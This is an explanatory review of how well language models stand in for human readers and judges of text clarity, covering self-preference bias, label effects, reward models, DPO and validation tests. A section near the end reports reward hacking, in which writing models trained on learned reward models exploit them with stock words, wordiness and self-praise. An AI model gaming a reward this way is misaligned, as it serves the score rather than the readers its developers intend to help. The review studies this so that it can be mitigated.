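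Low agreement can come from carelessness as well as differences in taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues required written reasons and excluded people who rushed or used AI to write them, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain it. The trained writers' higher agreement may partly reflect their similar training. But expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, experts who ranked summaries of cancer research by relevance had a kappa of only 0.11.

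Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that trained writers dislike. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, trained writers were less likely to choose those with higher detection scores, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of that effect. General readers didn't penalise passages that the detector flagged. An experienced editor who checks a hospital's leaflets for an artificial tone may therefore be removing things that patients don't mind.

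Besides adding fine-tuning, the second round used fewer authors and only GPT-4o. The change in authors is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because readers chose the model's passage more often after fine-tuning for 29 of 30 authors when judging style and for 24 of 30 when judging quality.

The study measured readers' preferences, not whether they could tell which passage a person had written. It also included no models as readers, so it can't show whether a model's choices would be closer to those of trained writers or general readers.

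### Do models prefer their own prose?

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) directly compares models with people. Five models each wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same five models then chose between each description and one written by a person. Research assistants also judged some of the pairs.

Żatuchin re-analysed published results in which five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77–95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 55–76% for the models and 29% for people.

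The gap may depend on the kind of text. In an early version of the study, people chose GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers 60% of the time. Across all five writers, the models chose model-written abstracts about 61% of the time, so models and people may differ little on abstracts. Product descriptions are meant to sell, and people may be more wary than models of polished sales language.

A model that chooses its own description isn't necessarily favouring itself. If GPT-4 chooses its own text 90% of the time, its descriptions may appeal to every model, or GPT-4 may like any model's writing. Żatuchin separated these possibilities with the following equation:

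Share choosing the model's text = overall average + writer effect + chooser effect + own-model premium + error

The writer effect is how much a model's descriptions appeal to all five models, and the chooser effect is how much a model favours model-written text in general. The own-model premium is any preference a model has for its own text beyond these two effects. In this design, it equals the average for the five cases where a model judges its own text minus the average for the other twenty. For products, those averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. Across all three kinds of text, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

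So the models mostly shared a preference for model-written text. The study would probably have detected an extra five-point preference for a model's own text, but not one of two or three points. Its five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business, though the underlying counts are public.

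Other studies differ on how much models favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other answer. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, depending on the model. Some of this preference may be justified, because a strong model's own answer is often correct. Żatuchin cites research that found most of strong judges' self-preference to be justified in this way on tasks with checkable answers.

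Style seems to explain part of the rest. According to Żatuchin's summary of *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Another study in his review found that LLM judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a model finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it. If this is right, models may also favour each other's writing, which they will tend to find predictable because models produce text by choosing likely words.

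Models may also approve their own work because they can't detect its errors. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* argues that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades. For example, a model that treats a false claim about blood thinners as true may include it in a leaflet and then approve the leaflet as a judge.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

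Models' shared preference for model-written text matters most when a model compares a human draft with a model's. If a hospital asks a model to choose between a nurse's leaflet and a chatbot's, the chatbot's leaflet has an advantage that it might not have with patients. When models wrote both drafts, much of this advantage should cancel out. That may help explain why *Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond* (2025) found that a panel of LLM judges approximated laypeople's preferences among summaries quite well.

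Asking several models doesn't correct a mismatch with readers if the models share the same preferences. In the study of cancer summaries, the models' rankings agreed much more closely with each other (kappa 0.36) than with the experts' rankings (0.16).

### What an "AI-written" label changes

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how beliefs about who wrote a text affect the judgements of people and models. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of two passages better matched a style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect.

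Some saw no labels and some saw correct ones. Others saw swapped labels, which attributed GPT-4's passage to Queneau and Queneau's to GPT-4. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Both people and models favoured whichever passage was labelled as human-written. The label's effect was about two and a half times as large on models as on people, and each of the 13 models showed a larger effect than people did. In a second experiment, 14 models each judged passages written by all 14, and swapping the labels changed their choices by 25.8 points. The preference for model-written text that Laurito and colleagues measured in models can therefore reverse when the models are told who wrote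 each passage.

The original labels may have exaggerated the bias, because they contrasted Queneau, a famous author, with "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Models showed a similar bias with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Haverals and Martin didn't repeat this test with people, so some of the human bias could come from respect for Queneau. If so, the true gap between models and people is even larger.

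However, a larger change in choices doesn't necessarily mean a stronger prejudice. People's tastes vary, so a label that makes a passage slightly less appealing changes only the choices of people who were almost undecided. Models' answers tend to cluster on the most likely option, so the same slight change could reverse many of their choices. Testing this would require ratings of how much each reader liked each passage, not just a record of which one they chose.

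The passage in Cockney dialect shows how far a label can change judgements of authenticity. The published translation of Queneau spells out the accent, while GPT-4 mostly used slang such as "geezer". Models chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time when the labels were correct and 90% when they were swapped, while people's choices changed by only 11.6 percentage points. With correct labels, the models praised the translation's commitment to the accent, but with swapped labels, some called it caricatured or nearly incomprehensible.

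Labels swayed models even when the exercise had a rule that anyone can check. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contains it nine times. The share of models choosing this attempt rose from 29% with correct labels to 64% when the label said a person had written it. Among people, the share fell from 39% to 18%. With only about 30 people in each group, that fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people became more lenient.

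Haverals and Martin also compared 5,846 pairs of explanations that the same model gave for the same passages under correct and swapped labels. When both explanations discussed clarity, the choice of clearer passage changed in only 9% of cases. The figure was about 25% for voice and naturalness and 30% for following the rules of a style. Three other models coded the explanations, and explanations written after a choice may not show what caused it. Still, the results suggest that a label distorts models' judgements of clarity less than their judgements of whether a voice sounds authentic.

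Labels can also make a model favour itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged sets of constraints that a writer might choose before starting a story. The sets contained no prose, so style couldn't reveal who had chosen them. Without labels, the models didn't favour their own sets. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored higher and sets labelled as another's scored lower, whether or not the label was true.

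A hospital can avoid these effects by not telling the model who wrote the leaflet, but that doesn't help if patients will see a notice that AI helped to write it. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test whether general readers would still prefer the models' passages after such a disclosure. Haverals and Martin's results suggest that readers would like the passages less, and that simulated readers would probably exaggerate the drop. Among people, the share choosing GPT-4's passage was 7.5 points lower with correct labels than without labels; among models, it was 19.6 points lower. Those figures come from literary exercises, however, and patients may care less about who wrote instructions than about who wrote a story.

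## Can training on human preferences close the gap?

Training on human preferences can make a model better at predicting which texts a particular audience will prefer, but the improvement often disappears with different readers or a different kind of text. The evidence that this training makes a model's own texts clearer is weaker. In a German study that trained models on the choices of people with intellectual disabilities, those readers liked the resulting texts slightly less than the ones the models wrote before the training.

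Jiang and colleagues proposed human-preference optimisation as a way to narrow the gap between models and people in evaluating text. A hospital, for example, could ask patients to choose between pairs of leaflets and train a model to predict their choices, which would directly target the gap. It could also use the same choices to train a model to write leaflets that patients like. This may not change the gap, because a model can learn to write better leaflets and still judge the clarity of leaflets as it did before.

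*Rewarding Creativity* (2026), for example, trains a model to judge stories using human and synthetic preferences, then uses that model's verdicts to train a second model to write stories. Any errors the first model makes in predicting readers' judgements carry over into the second model's training.

### How a judge learns from choices

The Bradley–Terry model, which turned teachers' choices into the CLEAR scores, gives numbers only to texts that people have compared. A reward model is a language model adapted to output such a number for any text, including one that nobody has rated. If it gives leaflets A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

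P(people prefer A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For each pair in the training data, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the reader's choice:

Loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2, the model predicts that 69% of patients will prefer A. If the next patient chooses A, the loss is 0.37. If the patient chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training adjusts the two scores by a larger amount.

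A reward model's predictions and loss depend only on the differences between its scores, so adding 10 to every score would change neither. The scores can therefore rank a hospital's leaflets without showing whether any of them is clear enough to print. They also don't show what readers disliked or misunderstood.

### How a writer learns from choices

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler way to train the writer, usually called DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Its loss for one pair of texts is

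Loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β ln[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

where

- x is the prompt, such as the original leaflet and an instruction to simplify it
- y₁ is the version the reader preferred, and y₂ is the other one
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to version y
- π₀(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, from before the training, gives to it
- β controls how closely the model has to stay to the frozen copy.

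At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred version four times as probable as before and the other version half as probable. With β at 0.1, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.1 × (ln 4 − ln 0.5) = 0.21, and the loss falls to 0.59.

The loss would be the same if the preferred version had become half as probable and the other version one-sixteenth as probable. DPO therefore raises the preferred version's probability relative to the other's, but doesn't guarantee that the model will write the preferred version more often.

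The quantity β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] scores each text, so researchers can also use a writing model trained with DPO as a judge. They check which of two texts had the larger proportional increase in probability during training, rather than asking the model to say which text is better.

### Do trained judges beat prompted ones?

Three studies trained judges on preferences about writing and tested them on texts left out of the training:

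| Test | Source of the preferences | Trained judge | Best prompted model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Votes on Reddit | 78% | 73% | 50% |
| Writing Quality Benchmark | Mostly expert writers | 74% | 64% | 50% |
| StoryRMB | Models' votes, checked by people | 75% | 66% | 25% |

The trained judge outperformed the prompted models in every comparison, but those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The details make the trained judge's advantage look smaller than it does in the table.

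Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in response to prompts. They trained judges on 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023 and tested them on 2,480 later pairs. In each pair, the winning story had clearly more votes even though it was posted later, so its lead didn't come from being visible for longer. The researchers also removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. Without this step, a small judge learned to choose the longer story in most cases.

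The training greatly improved small models' agreement with the voters. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with them on 58% of the pairs when prompted, and a trained judge of the same size agreed on 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted model, reached 73%.

Fein and colleagues then tested the trained judge with new readers and new stories. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 online workers compared the stories that the judge had scored highest and lowest. The workers chose the highest-scored story 57% of the time and the lowest-scored one 41% of the time. The best prompted judge did no better than chance. These pairs had the largest differences in score, so they should have been the easiest to predict. Much of what the trained judge had learned was probably specific to Reddit voters or to stories written by people.

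The Writing Quality Benchmark comes from Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* They trained a judge on just 1,000 paragraphs by language models, each paired with a version that an expert writer had edited. The next table compares it with OpenAI's o3, the best prompted model, on the benchmark's five collections:

| Collection | Trained judge | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror (human against model-written texts) | 99.8% | 67.7% |
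| LAMP (model-written paragraphs and expert edits) | 72.6% | 41.4% |
| Art or Artifice (stories by people and models) | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| Style Mimic (authors against their human imitators) | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| LM Arena (crowd votes on models' answers) | 51.0% | 59.6% |

The trained judge's lead comes entirely from the first two rows. The LAMP pairs are the same kind as its training data. On Synthetic Mirror, the AI detector Pangram scored 100% without assessing quality, so the trained judge may just have learned to recognise a model's prose. That would still be useful, because GPT-4o, when prompted, picked the expert-preferred text in only 7.5% of these pairs. But on the other three collections, o3 averaged 71% and the trained judge 66%. On the crowd votes, the judge trained on experts' edits did no better than chance, which fits the disagreement between trained and general readers over imitations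 of famous authors.

The judge's scores also predict writers' preferences better when they are further apart. Chakrabarty and colleagues had nine professional writers rank drafts and edited versions of the same texts. When the judge's scores for two versions differed by half a point or less on its ten-point scale, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When the scores differed by more than three points, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one 80% of the time.

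*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could pick the preferred story out of four. Qwen3-8B did so 53.5% of the time when prompted and 75.0% after training. The judge from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* scored 24.0%, about the same as random guessing. A trained judge can evidently do very well on one collection and no better than chance on another.

Most of the preferences in StoryAlign also don't come directly from human readers. For most of the test, four language models voted on the best story and people checked the result, so a judge can score well partly by agreeing with other models. Of the roughly 100,000 training pairs, only about 6,000 are based on the number of people who read each story. The rest come from a model's judgements or from rules, such as treating a human original as better than a model's rewrite.

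General-purpose reward models, which companies train on preferences about chatbot answers, seem to be poor judges of style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, chosen so that neither text had obvious errors. Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, and prompted language models averaged 53.9%. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% in English. The paper's abstract attributes that figure to reasoning reward models in general, but the three it tested averaged about 65% across English and Chinese. Two of the ordinary reward models have identical published scores in seven of the eight English genres, which looks like a copying error.

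The benefit of reasoning is therefore uncertain. In *LitBench*, training a judge to reason first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

All these tests concern stories or general prose quality. A model trained on patients' choices between leaflets might judge similar leaflets better than a prompted model does, but none of these studies collected such choices.

### Training on the choices of struggling readers

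The closest work to the hospital's problem is *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization* (Gao, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which studies simplified German news and uses the preferences of its intended readers. Earlier systems mostly learned from formulas or experts. For example, *ReadCtrl* (Tran, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model to hit a requested readability-formula score, and evaluators preferred the model's texts to GPT-4's by 52.1% to 35.7%.

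The researchers started with three open models they had already trained to simplify sentences. Fifteen adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities saw pairs of simplified sentences on a tablet and chose one by pressing the button under it, labelled "I understand this text better" in German. Four experts in text simplification judged the same 3,009 pairs. The researchers then trained each model with DPO twice, once on each group's choices.

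| | Readers with intellectual disabilities | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with their own earlier choices (kappa) | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| New choices by the same group that the trained models predicted | 44–52% | 61% |
| Preference for texts from after the training | 44% | 57% |

The last row averages the three models. For each model, people compared 50 texts generated before DPO training with 50 generated after it. The improvement according to the experts was statistically significant for one of the three models when all four experts were included. The readers with intellectual disabilities preferred the earlier texts on average, although the researchers had picked the four most consistent readers for this test.

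Inconsistent choices probably explain much of the failure. A kappa of 0.07 means that readers who saw the same pair twice made the same choice about 53% of the time. If each choice mixes a stable preference with chance, even a judge that predicted every stable preference correctly would match at most about 63% of the choices. The readers also chose the left-hand text only 37% of the time, although the order was random, so some may have pressed the right-hand button out of habit.

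They may still have had real preferences. Many pairs were nearly equivalent, and the sentences came without the rest of the article. Comparing two texts may also be tiring for people who find reading hard. Gao and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, asking people whether a single text is acceptable. Another training method, KTO, can learn from those answers.

Experts' choices are more consistent, but they apparently can't substitute for those of readers with disabilities. When Gao and colleagues trained the models on the experts' choices, the models' accuracy in predicting the choices of the most consistent readers with disabilities stayed around 50%. Noise in those readers' choices explains some of this, but the result doesn't support the common practice of using experts' judgements in place of theirs.

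For all six models, the training also moved the texts further in meaning from human-written simplifications, according to an automatic measure. Two of the experts saw the original sentences, but the readers with disabilities did not, so those readers couldn't have noticed if a simplified version left something out.

Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation*, say this evaluation indicates that DPO is effective for personalising simplification. That fits the experts' results but not those of the intended readers.

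Other projects that use DPO or similar methods for simplification involve readers less. In *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025), a language model chooses the preferred version in each training pair, so the simplification model is trained to match an LLM's preferences. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its models mainly by a complexity score from another model, along with manual ratings of simplicity, fluency and faithfulness. Such training may produce simpler texts, but it can't correct the judging model's scores or choices where they differ from readers' judgements.

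### When one score has to serve several audiences

Suppose 1,000 people compare two leaflets. Of the 900 general readers, 60% prefer A, which is short and friendly. Of the 100 pharmacists, only 15% prefer A, because it is vague about missed doses. That makes 540 + 15 = 555 votes for A, or 55.5%. A reward model that fits these votes will score A higher than B by

ln(0.555 / 0.445) ≈ 0.22

The general readers' votes alone would give a gap of 0.41 in A's favour, and the pharmacists' alone a gap of 1.73 in B's favour. The pooled score of 0.22 looks like a mild preference that everyone shares, which hides the pharmacists' strong preference for B.

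The result also depends on whom the hospital recruited. If pharmacists had cast more than about 22% of the votes, B would have won. A small gap can also have a large effect on a model's writing. With β at 0.1, a model that fits the pooled votes through DPO will make A about nine times as probable relative to B as it was before, since e^(0.22 / 0.1) ≈ 9.

The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each audience, as Gao and colleagues did. This worked to some extent for the experts and failed for the readers with disabilities. Each model also has less training data, which matters when a group is small or its choices are noisy. A hospital could instead train one model on all the votes, labelled by group, so that it can learn the groups' shared preferences from their combined data. Either way, someone still has to decide whose preference counts when the groups disagree. For the friendly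 leaflet, the pharmacists may be right about the danger while the patients are right that B is hard to read, and the best solution is probably a third version.

Even a single group's score can hide disagreement among its members. Agreement between the readers with disabilities in Gao and colleagues' study was close to zero, so the target group's overall preference may be shared by very few of them.

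### Preferring a text and understanding it

The main objection to training on human preferences is that people may prefer a text they understand less well. In the invented example at the start, patients rated version A the clearest of three leaflets, although nearly half misunderstood what to do about a missed dose. A model trained on those ratings to judge leaflets would learn to favour A, and a model trained on them to write leaflets would produce more like it. More ratings wouldn't help, because they would still measure how clear patients find a leaflet, not how well they understand it.

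Experiments that measure both perceived ease and comprehension don't show this happening on average, but they do suggest that the two are only loosely linked. In Guidroz and colleagues' randomised study, people who read simplified texts answered 3.9 percentage points more questions correctly and rated the texts 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. The improvement in comprehension was about the same whether or not they could look back at the text. However, if a program is going to select texts by preference, it matters whether the versions that feel easiest are also the ones people understand best. The study doesn't show this, because it compared averages for all the simplified and original texts.

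The gap between the two measures was wider in *KnowledgeGain*. People strongly preferred the articles by the model trained on LLMSim's selections, but did only slightly better on the questions after reading them.

Simpler wording also doesn't always improve comprehension, because readers may lack background knowledge. *Evaluating LLMs for Targeted Concept Simplification for Domain-Specific Texts* (2024) cites research suggesting that simpler words and sentences help groups such as language learners and people with dyslexia, but may not improve comprehension for adults in general. Examples and explanations can help readers who don't know the subject, but they make a text longer, and a patient comparing two leaflets at a glance might well choose the shorter one.

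The obvious response is to train the model on measured reading outcomes instead of stated preferences. If more patients answer questions correctly after reading B than after reading A, B becomes the preferred text in the training pair, regardless of which one patients say they prefer. The formulas for the reward model and DPO stay the same. Researchers could use reading times in the same way.

Comprehension data are much harder to collect, though. One person can compare two leaflets in a minute, but can't give a fair comprehension score for the second after learning the answers from the first. Differences between versions are also small. Suppose 74% of patients would answer a question correctly after reading leaflet A and 70% after reading leaflet B, which is about the size of the improvement that Guidroz and colleagues found. With ten patients per leaflet, A would score higher only about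 58% of the time, counting ties as half. With 100 patients per leaflet, A would score higher about 74% of the time. A training set of several thousand reliable pairs would therefore need an enormous number of readers, unless each of them answered many questions.

Researchers have tried parts of this approach. In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli and colleagues collected comprehension answers, difficulty ratings and response times from readers with and without intellectual disabilities, so these data can be gathered from the people Gao and colleagues wanted to help. Moreno and Martínez propose using comprehension scores to train models, but only as a future step. *KnowledgeGain* selected training articles by comprehension, but the answers came from simulated readers. Work on reading behaviour has gone further.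 The gaze-guided system used predicted eye movements to steer a writer, and tests with real readers then confirmed the effect.

If training on comprehension always uses the same six questions to decide which leaflet wins, the writer may learn to repeat the six answers and neglect everything else. The hospital would need to vary the questions and use some only for testing.

### What happens when a writer trains on a judge for too long

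A reward model only approximates what readers like, and a language model trained on it will eventually produce texts that score well for the wrong reasons. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. A reward model that is right about 78% of ordinary pairs can still fail badly when used for training, because training searches for the highest-scoring texts, including those it overrates most.

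Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, show this with LitBench's reward model. They used it to train a writing model for 200 steps. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Perhaps Reddit voters had mildly preferred science fiction, and training exaggerated that preference.

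The same thing happened with a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A psychologist who compares two replies at a time would have no reason to object, because the opening is harmless in a single reply and becomes a problem only when someone reads many of them.

The most common way to exploit a reward model is to write longer answers. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), people tend to rate longer answers higher, partly because complex answers are hard to evaluate, and reward models learn this preference. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that one writing model trained on an ordinary reward model spent about 22% of its average response explaining or praising its own work, compared with about 4% when both the kind of reward model and the training method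 were different. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports stock openings such as "Early morning..." and sophisticated terms that added no content.

Most of this evidence comes from automatic measures, but *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) also includes human rankings. Of the models it trained to write free-form answers, the one trained on a general reward model received the highest scores from LLM judges, but human annotators consistently ranked it low because its answers were wordy. In this case, training on learned preferences widened the gap between LLM and human judgements.

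Penalising length is a tempting solution, but it can change a model's grammar in ways nobody intended, as the experiment with omitted "that" showed. Baldo and colleagues tried a more flexible remedy. Every five steps, a second language model looks through a sample of 32 texts for habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes a description of any new one. A third model then checks every text for the listed habits, and the reward becomes

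Reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the text

A story with two of the habits loses one point. Habits drop off the list during training once they disappear. With this method, the writer finished at 60.5 on the benchmark instead of 54.8, but still below its peak of 62.1. Retraining the reward model on the identified habits didn't prevent over-optimisation.

The method relies on a language model to find faults in the texts. The model can catch a word that turns up in every story, but it may miss other faults, such as a phrase that patients misread. Baldo and colleagues also did not have human readers compare the stories, so the improvement has so far been shown only on a benchmark.

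## How can a simulated reader be tested before it replaces people?

To test a simulated reader, a hospital needs to compare the model's answers with those of people from the intended audience who have read some of the same texts. About 100 texts are often enough to show whether a model rates them as well as one more person would. Replacing people altogether requires much stronger evidence. In recent studies of simulated survey respondents, models given no real answers provided at most as much information as a few dozen interviews per question, and sometimes almost none.

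### A procedure the hospital could follow

1. Write down the decision that the simulated reader will inform, and what result would count as good enough. Choosing the clearer of two drafts requires only the right order, while deciding whether a leaflet is ready to print also requires the right level.
2. Choose the human measure that matters for that decision. For advice about missed doses, it is the share of patients who can say what to do, not how clear they find the leaflet.
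3. Recruit people who resemble the leaflet's actual readers.
4. Set aside some texts and some people for the final test, and don't use them while adjusting the prompt.
5. Compare the model's answers with people's on average level, ranking, spread and subgroups.

The result of a test can depend on which people the model is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so they weren't random, and the experts predicted them no better than the judge did. A hospital that tests its simulated patients against its own doctors may therefore learn very little about real patients.

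Testing on new texts matters because a model may have memorised old ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants. Only one had tested the models on new scenarios. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely case of memorisation. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, Claude Fable 5.2 estimated the results as accurately as a random sample of 345 people would. On six other survey programmes, its estimates were only as accurate as those from samples of 13 to 79 people. The hospital's drafts are good test material because they are unpublished.

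Suppose 200 patients each read ten of 100 short passages and answer a question about each, so that every passage gets 20 answers. Patients answer 74% of the questions correctly and simulated patients 88%. Across the passages, the two success rates have a correlation of 0.7. The simulated patients are useful for finding the weakest passages, but their success rate is 14 points too high. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.58 to 0.79 with 100 passages, but it would be about 0.37 to 0.87 with only 20.

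To compare the spread, the hospital would check how often real and simulated patients choose each wrong answer or "I don't know", and how much individual scores vary within each set. It should also break the results down by subgroup. The real patients' 74% could be an average of 80% among fluent readers of English and 50% among the fifth of patients who aren't fluent. If the simulated patients score 88% in both subgroups, their score is 8 points too high for fluent readers and 38 points too high for the rest.

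### Allowing for noise in human ratings

Human ratings are partly noise, so even a perfect model would not have a correlation of 1 with them. The reliability of a panel's average ratings is the share of their variance that reflects stable differences between the texts. To estimate it, researchers can start from the split-half correlation, h, and allow for the full panel being twice as large as each half:

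Reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

If h is 0.47, the reliability is 0.64.

The highest correlation we can expect between a model's scores and readers' average ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variance that is stable rather than noise. Suppose the average ratings have a variance of 1, of which 0.64 is stable and 0.36 is noise. A perfect model would reproduce the stable part exactly. Its scores would have a standard deviation of √0.64 = 0.8 and a covariance of 0.64 with the ratings, so the correlation would be 0.64 / (0.8 × 1) = 0.80.

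On the science summaries, Llama 3.3 70B's scores had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.64, the corrected correlation would be

0.56 / √0.64 = 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70

The model would then account for 49% of the stable differences between texts, rather than the 31% that the raw correlation suggests.

The same calculation applies to the teachers' ratings of the CLEAR excerpts. Their split-half correlation of 0.63 implies a reliability of 0.77, which limits a model's correlation with the ratings to about 0.88. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76, so it could still improve. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) argues more generally that agreement between human raters understates what a model can achieve, especially when the raters are noisy.

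Noise sometimes explains only a little of a model's poor result. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.262 between a model's scores and people's ratings of how safe places look in photographs. The highest correlation possible given the noise was 0.737, and correcting for this raised the model's correlation to only 0.355.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. If the hospital estimated reliability at 0.36 when it was really 0.64, the corrected correlation in the example would be 0.93 instead of 0.70. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) gives a ceiling of about 0.30 for workers' ratings averaged by occupation, but the reported uncertainty in the split-half correlation is consistent with ceilings from about 0.14 to 0.40. Neither the correction nor the split-half baseline can show that the hospital asked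 the wrong people, since both of the panels that Narayanan compared were reliable.

A model can score well below the highest possible agreement with a panel of raters and still do better than one person. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the fluency of language learners' speech. A perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.99 with their average rating, while a single trained rater reached about 0.62. The right standard depends on whether the model is replacing one rater or the whole panel.

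### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for replacing one rater. It asks whether a model represents a group of annotators, meaning people who rate or label texts, at least as well as one of the group's own members does:

1. At least three people and the model rate the same texts, usually 50 to 100.
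2. The researchers set one person aside. For each text, they measure how far that person's rating and the model's rating are from the ratings of everyone else.
3. They calculate the share of texts on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. They test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
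5. They repeat this for every person, using a stricter threshold for significance because they are running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three patients rate a leaflet 2, 4 and 5, and the model gives it 4. When the researchers set aside the patient who answered 2, the model is closer to the other two. Over 100 leaflets, the model is at least as close as this patient on 60, and the patient is at least as close as the model on 64. With ε at 0.1, the model wins against this patient only if 60% is significantly higher than 54% (64% minus ε). With 100 leaflets it isn't, so the model doesn't win.

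Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance (ε) of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, mainly because experts cost more. For advice that could harm patients, a hospital should probably choose a smaller allowance or require the model to beat more than half of the people.

The test assumes that the texts are a fair sample of those the model will rate later, and that the group's shared view is the right target. It also assumes that the people are competent, since a model can easily beat careless raters. Calderon and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how well the people agreed with each other. When they tried six models on ten collections of ratings, at least one model passed on nine of them.

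This test suits LLM judges better than simulated readers. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the group's average rating gets a perfect score. This is true even when patients are split between ratings of 1 and 5, and the model's rating of 3 is unlike any of theirs.

A model can also pass without telling good texts from bad. When people rated the factual consistency of summaries, 89% of their scores were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B was the only model that gave 5s about as often, and the only one that passed on consistency without being shown examples. Yet across all the qualities people rated, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs. Similarly, if nearly all patients call every leaflet "very clear", a model that does the same may pass even if it can't tell clear leaflets from unclear ones.

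*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for the same people to rate every text. Its program repeatedly draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale like kappa's, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so agreement with the model included may fall to 0.56.

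Omar and colleagues tested 201 pairings of a model with a set of ratings. With a standard prompt, 35% of the pairings passed, and with the best prompt for each pairing, 47% passed. About 100 items were often enough for the test. They recommend it only when agreement among humans is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when that agreement is below 0.1.

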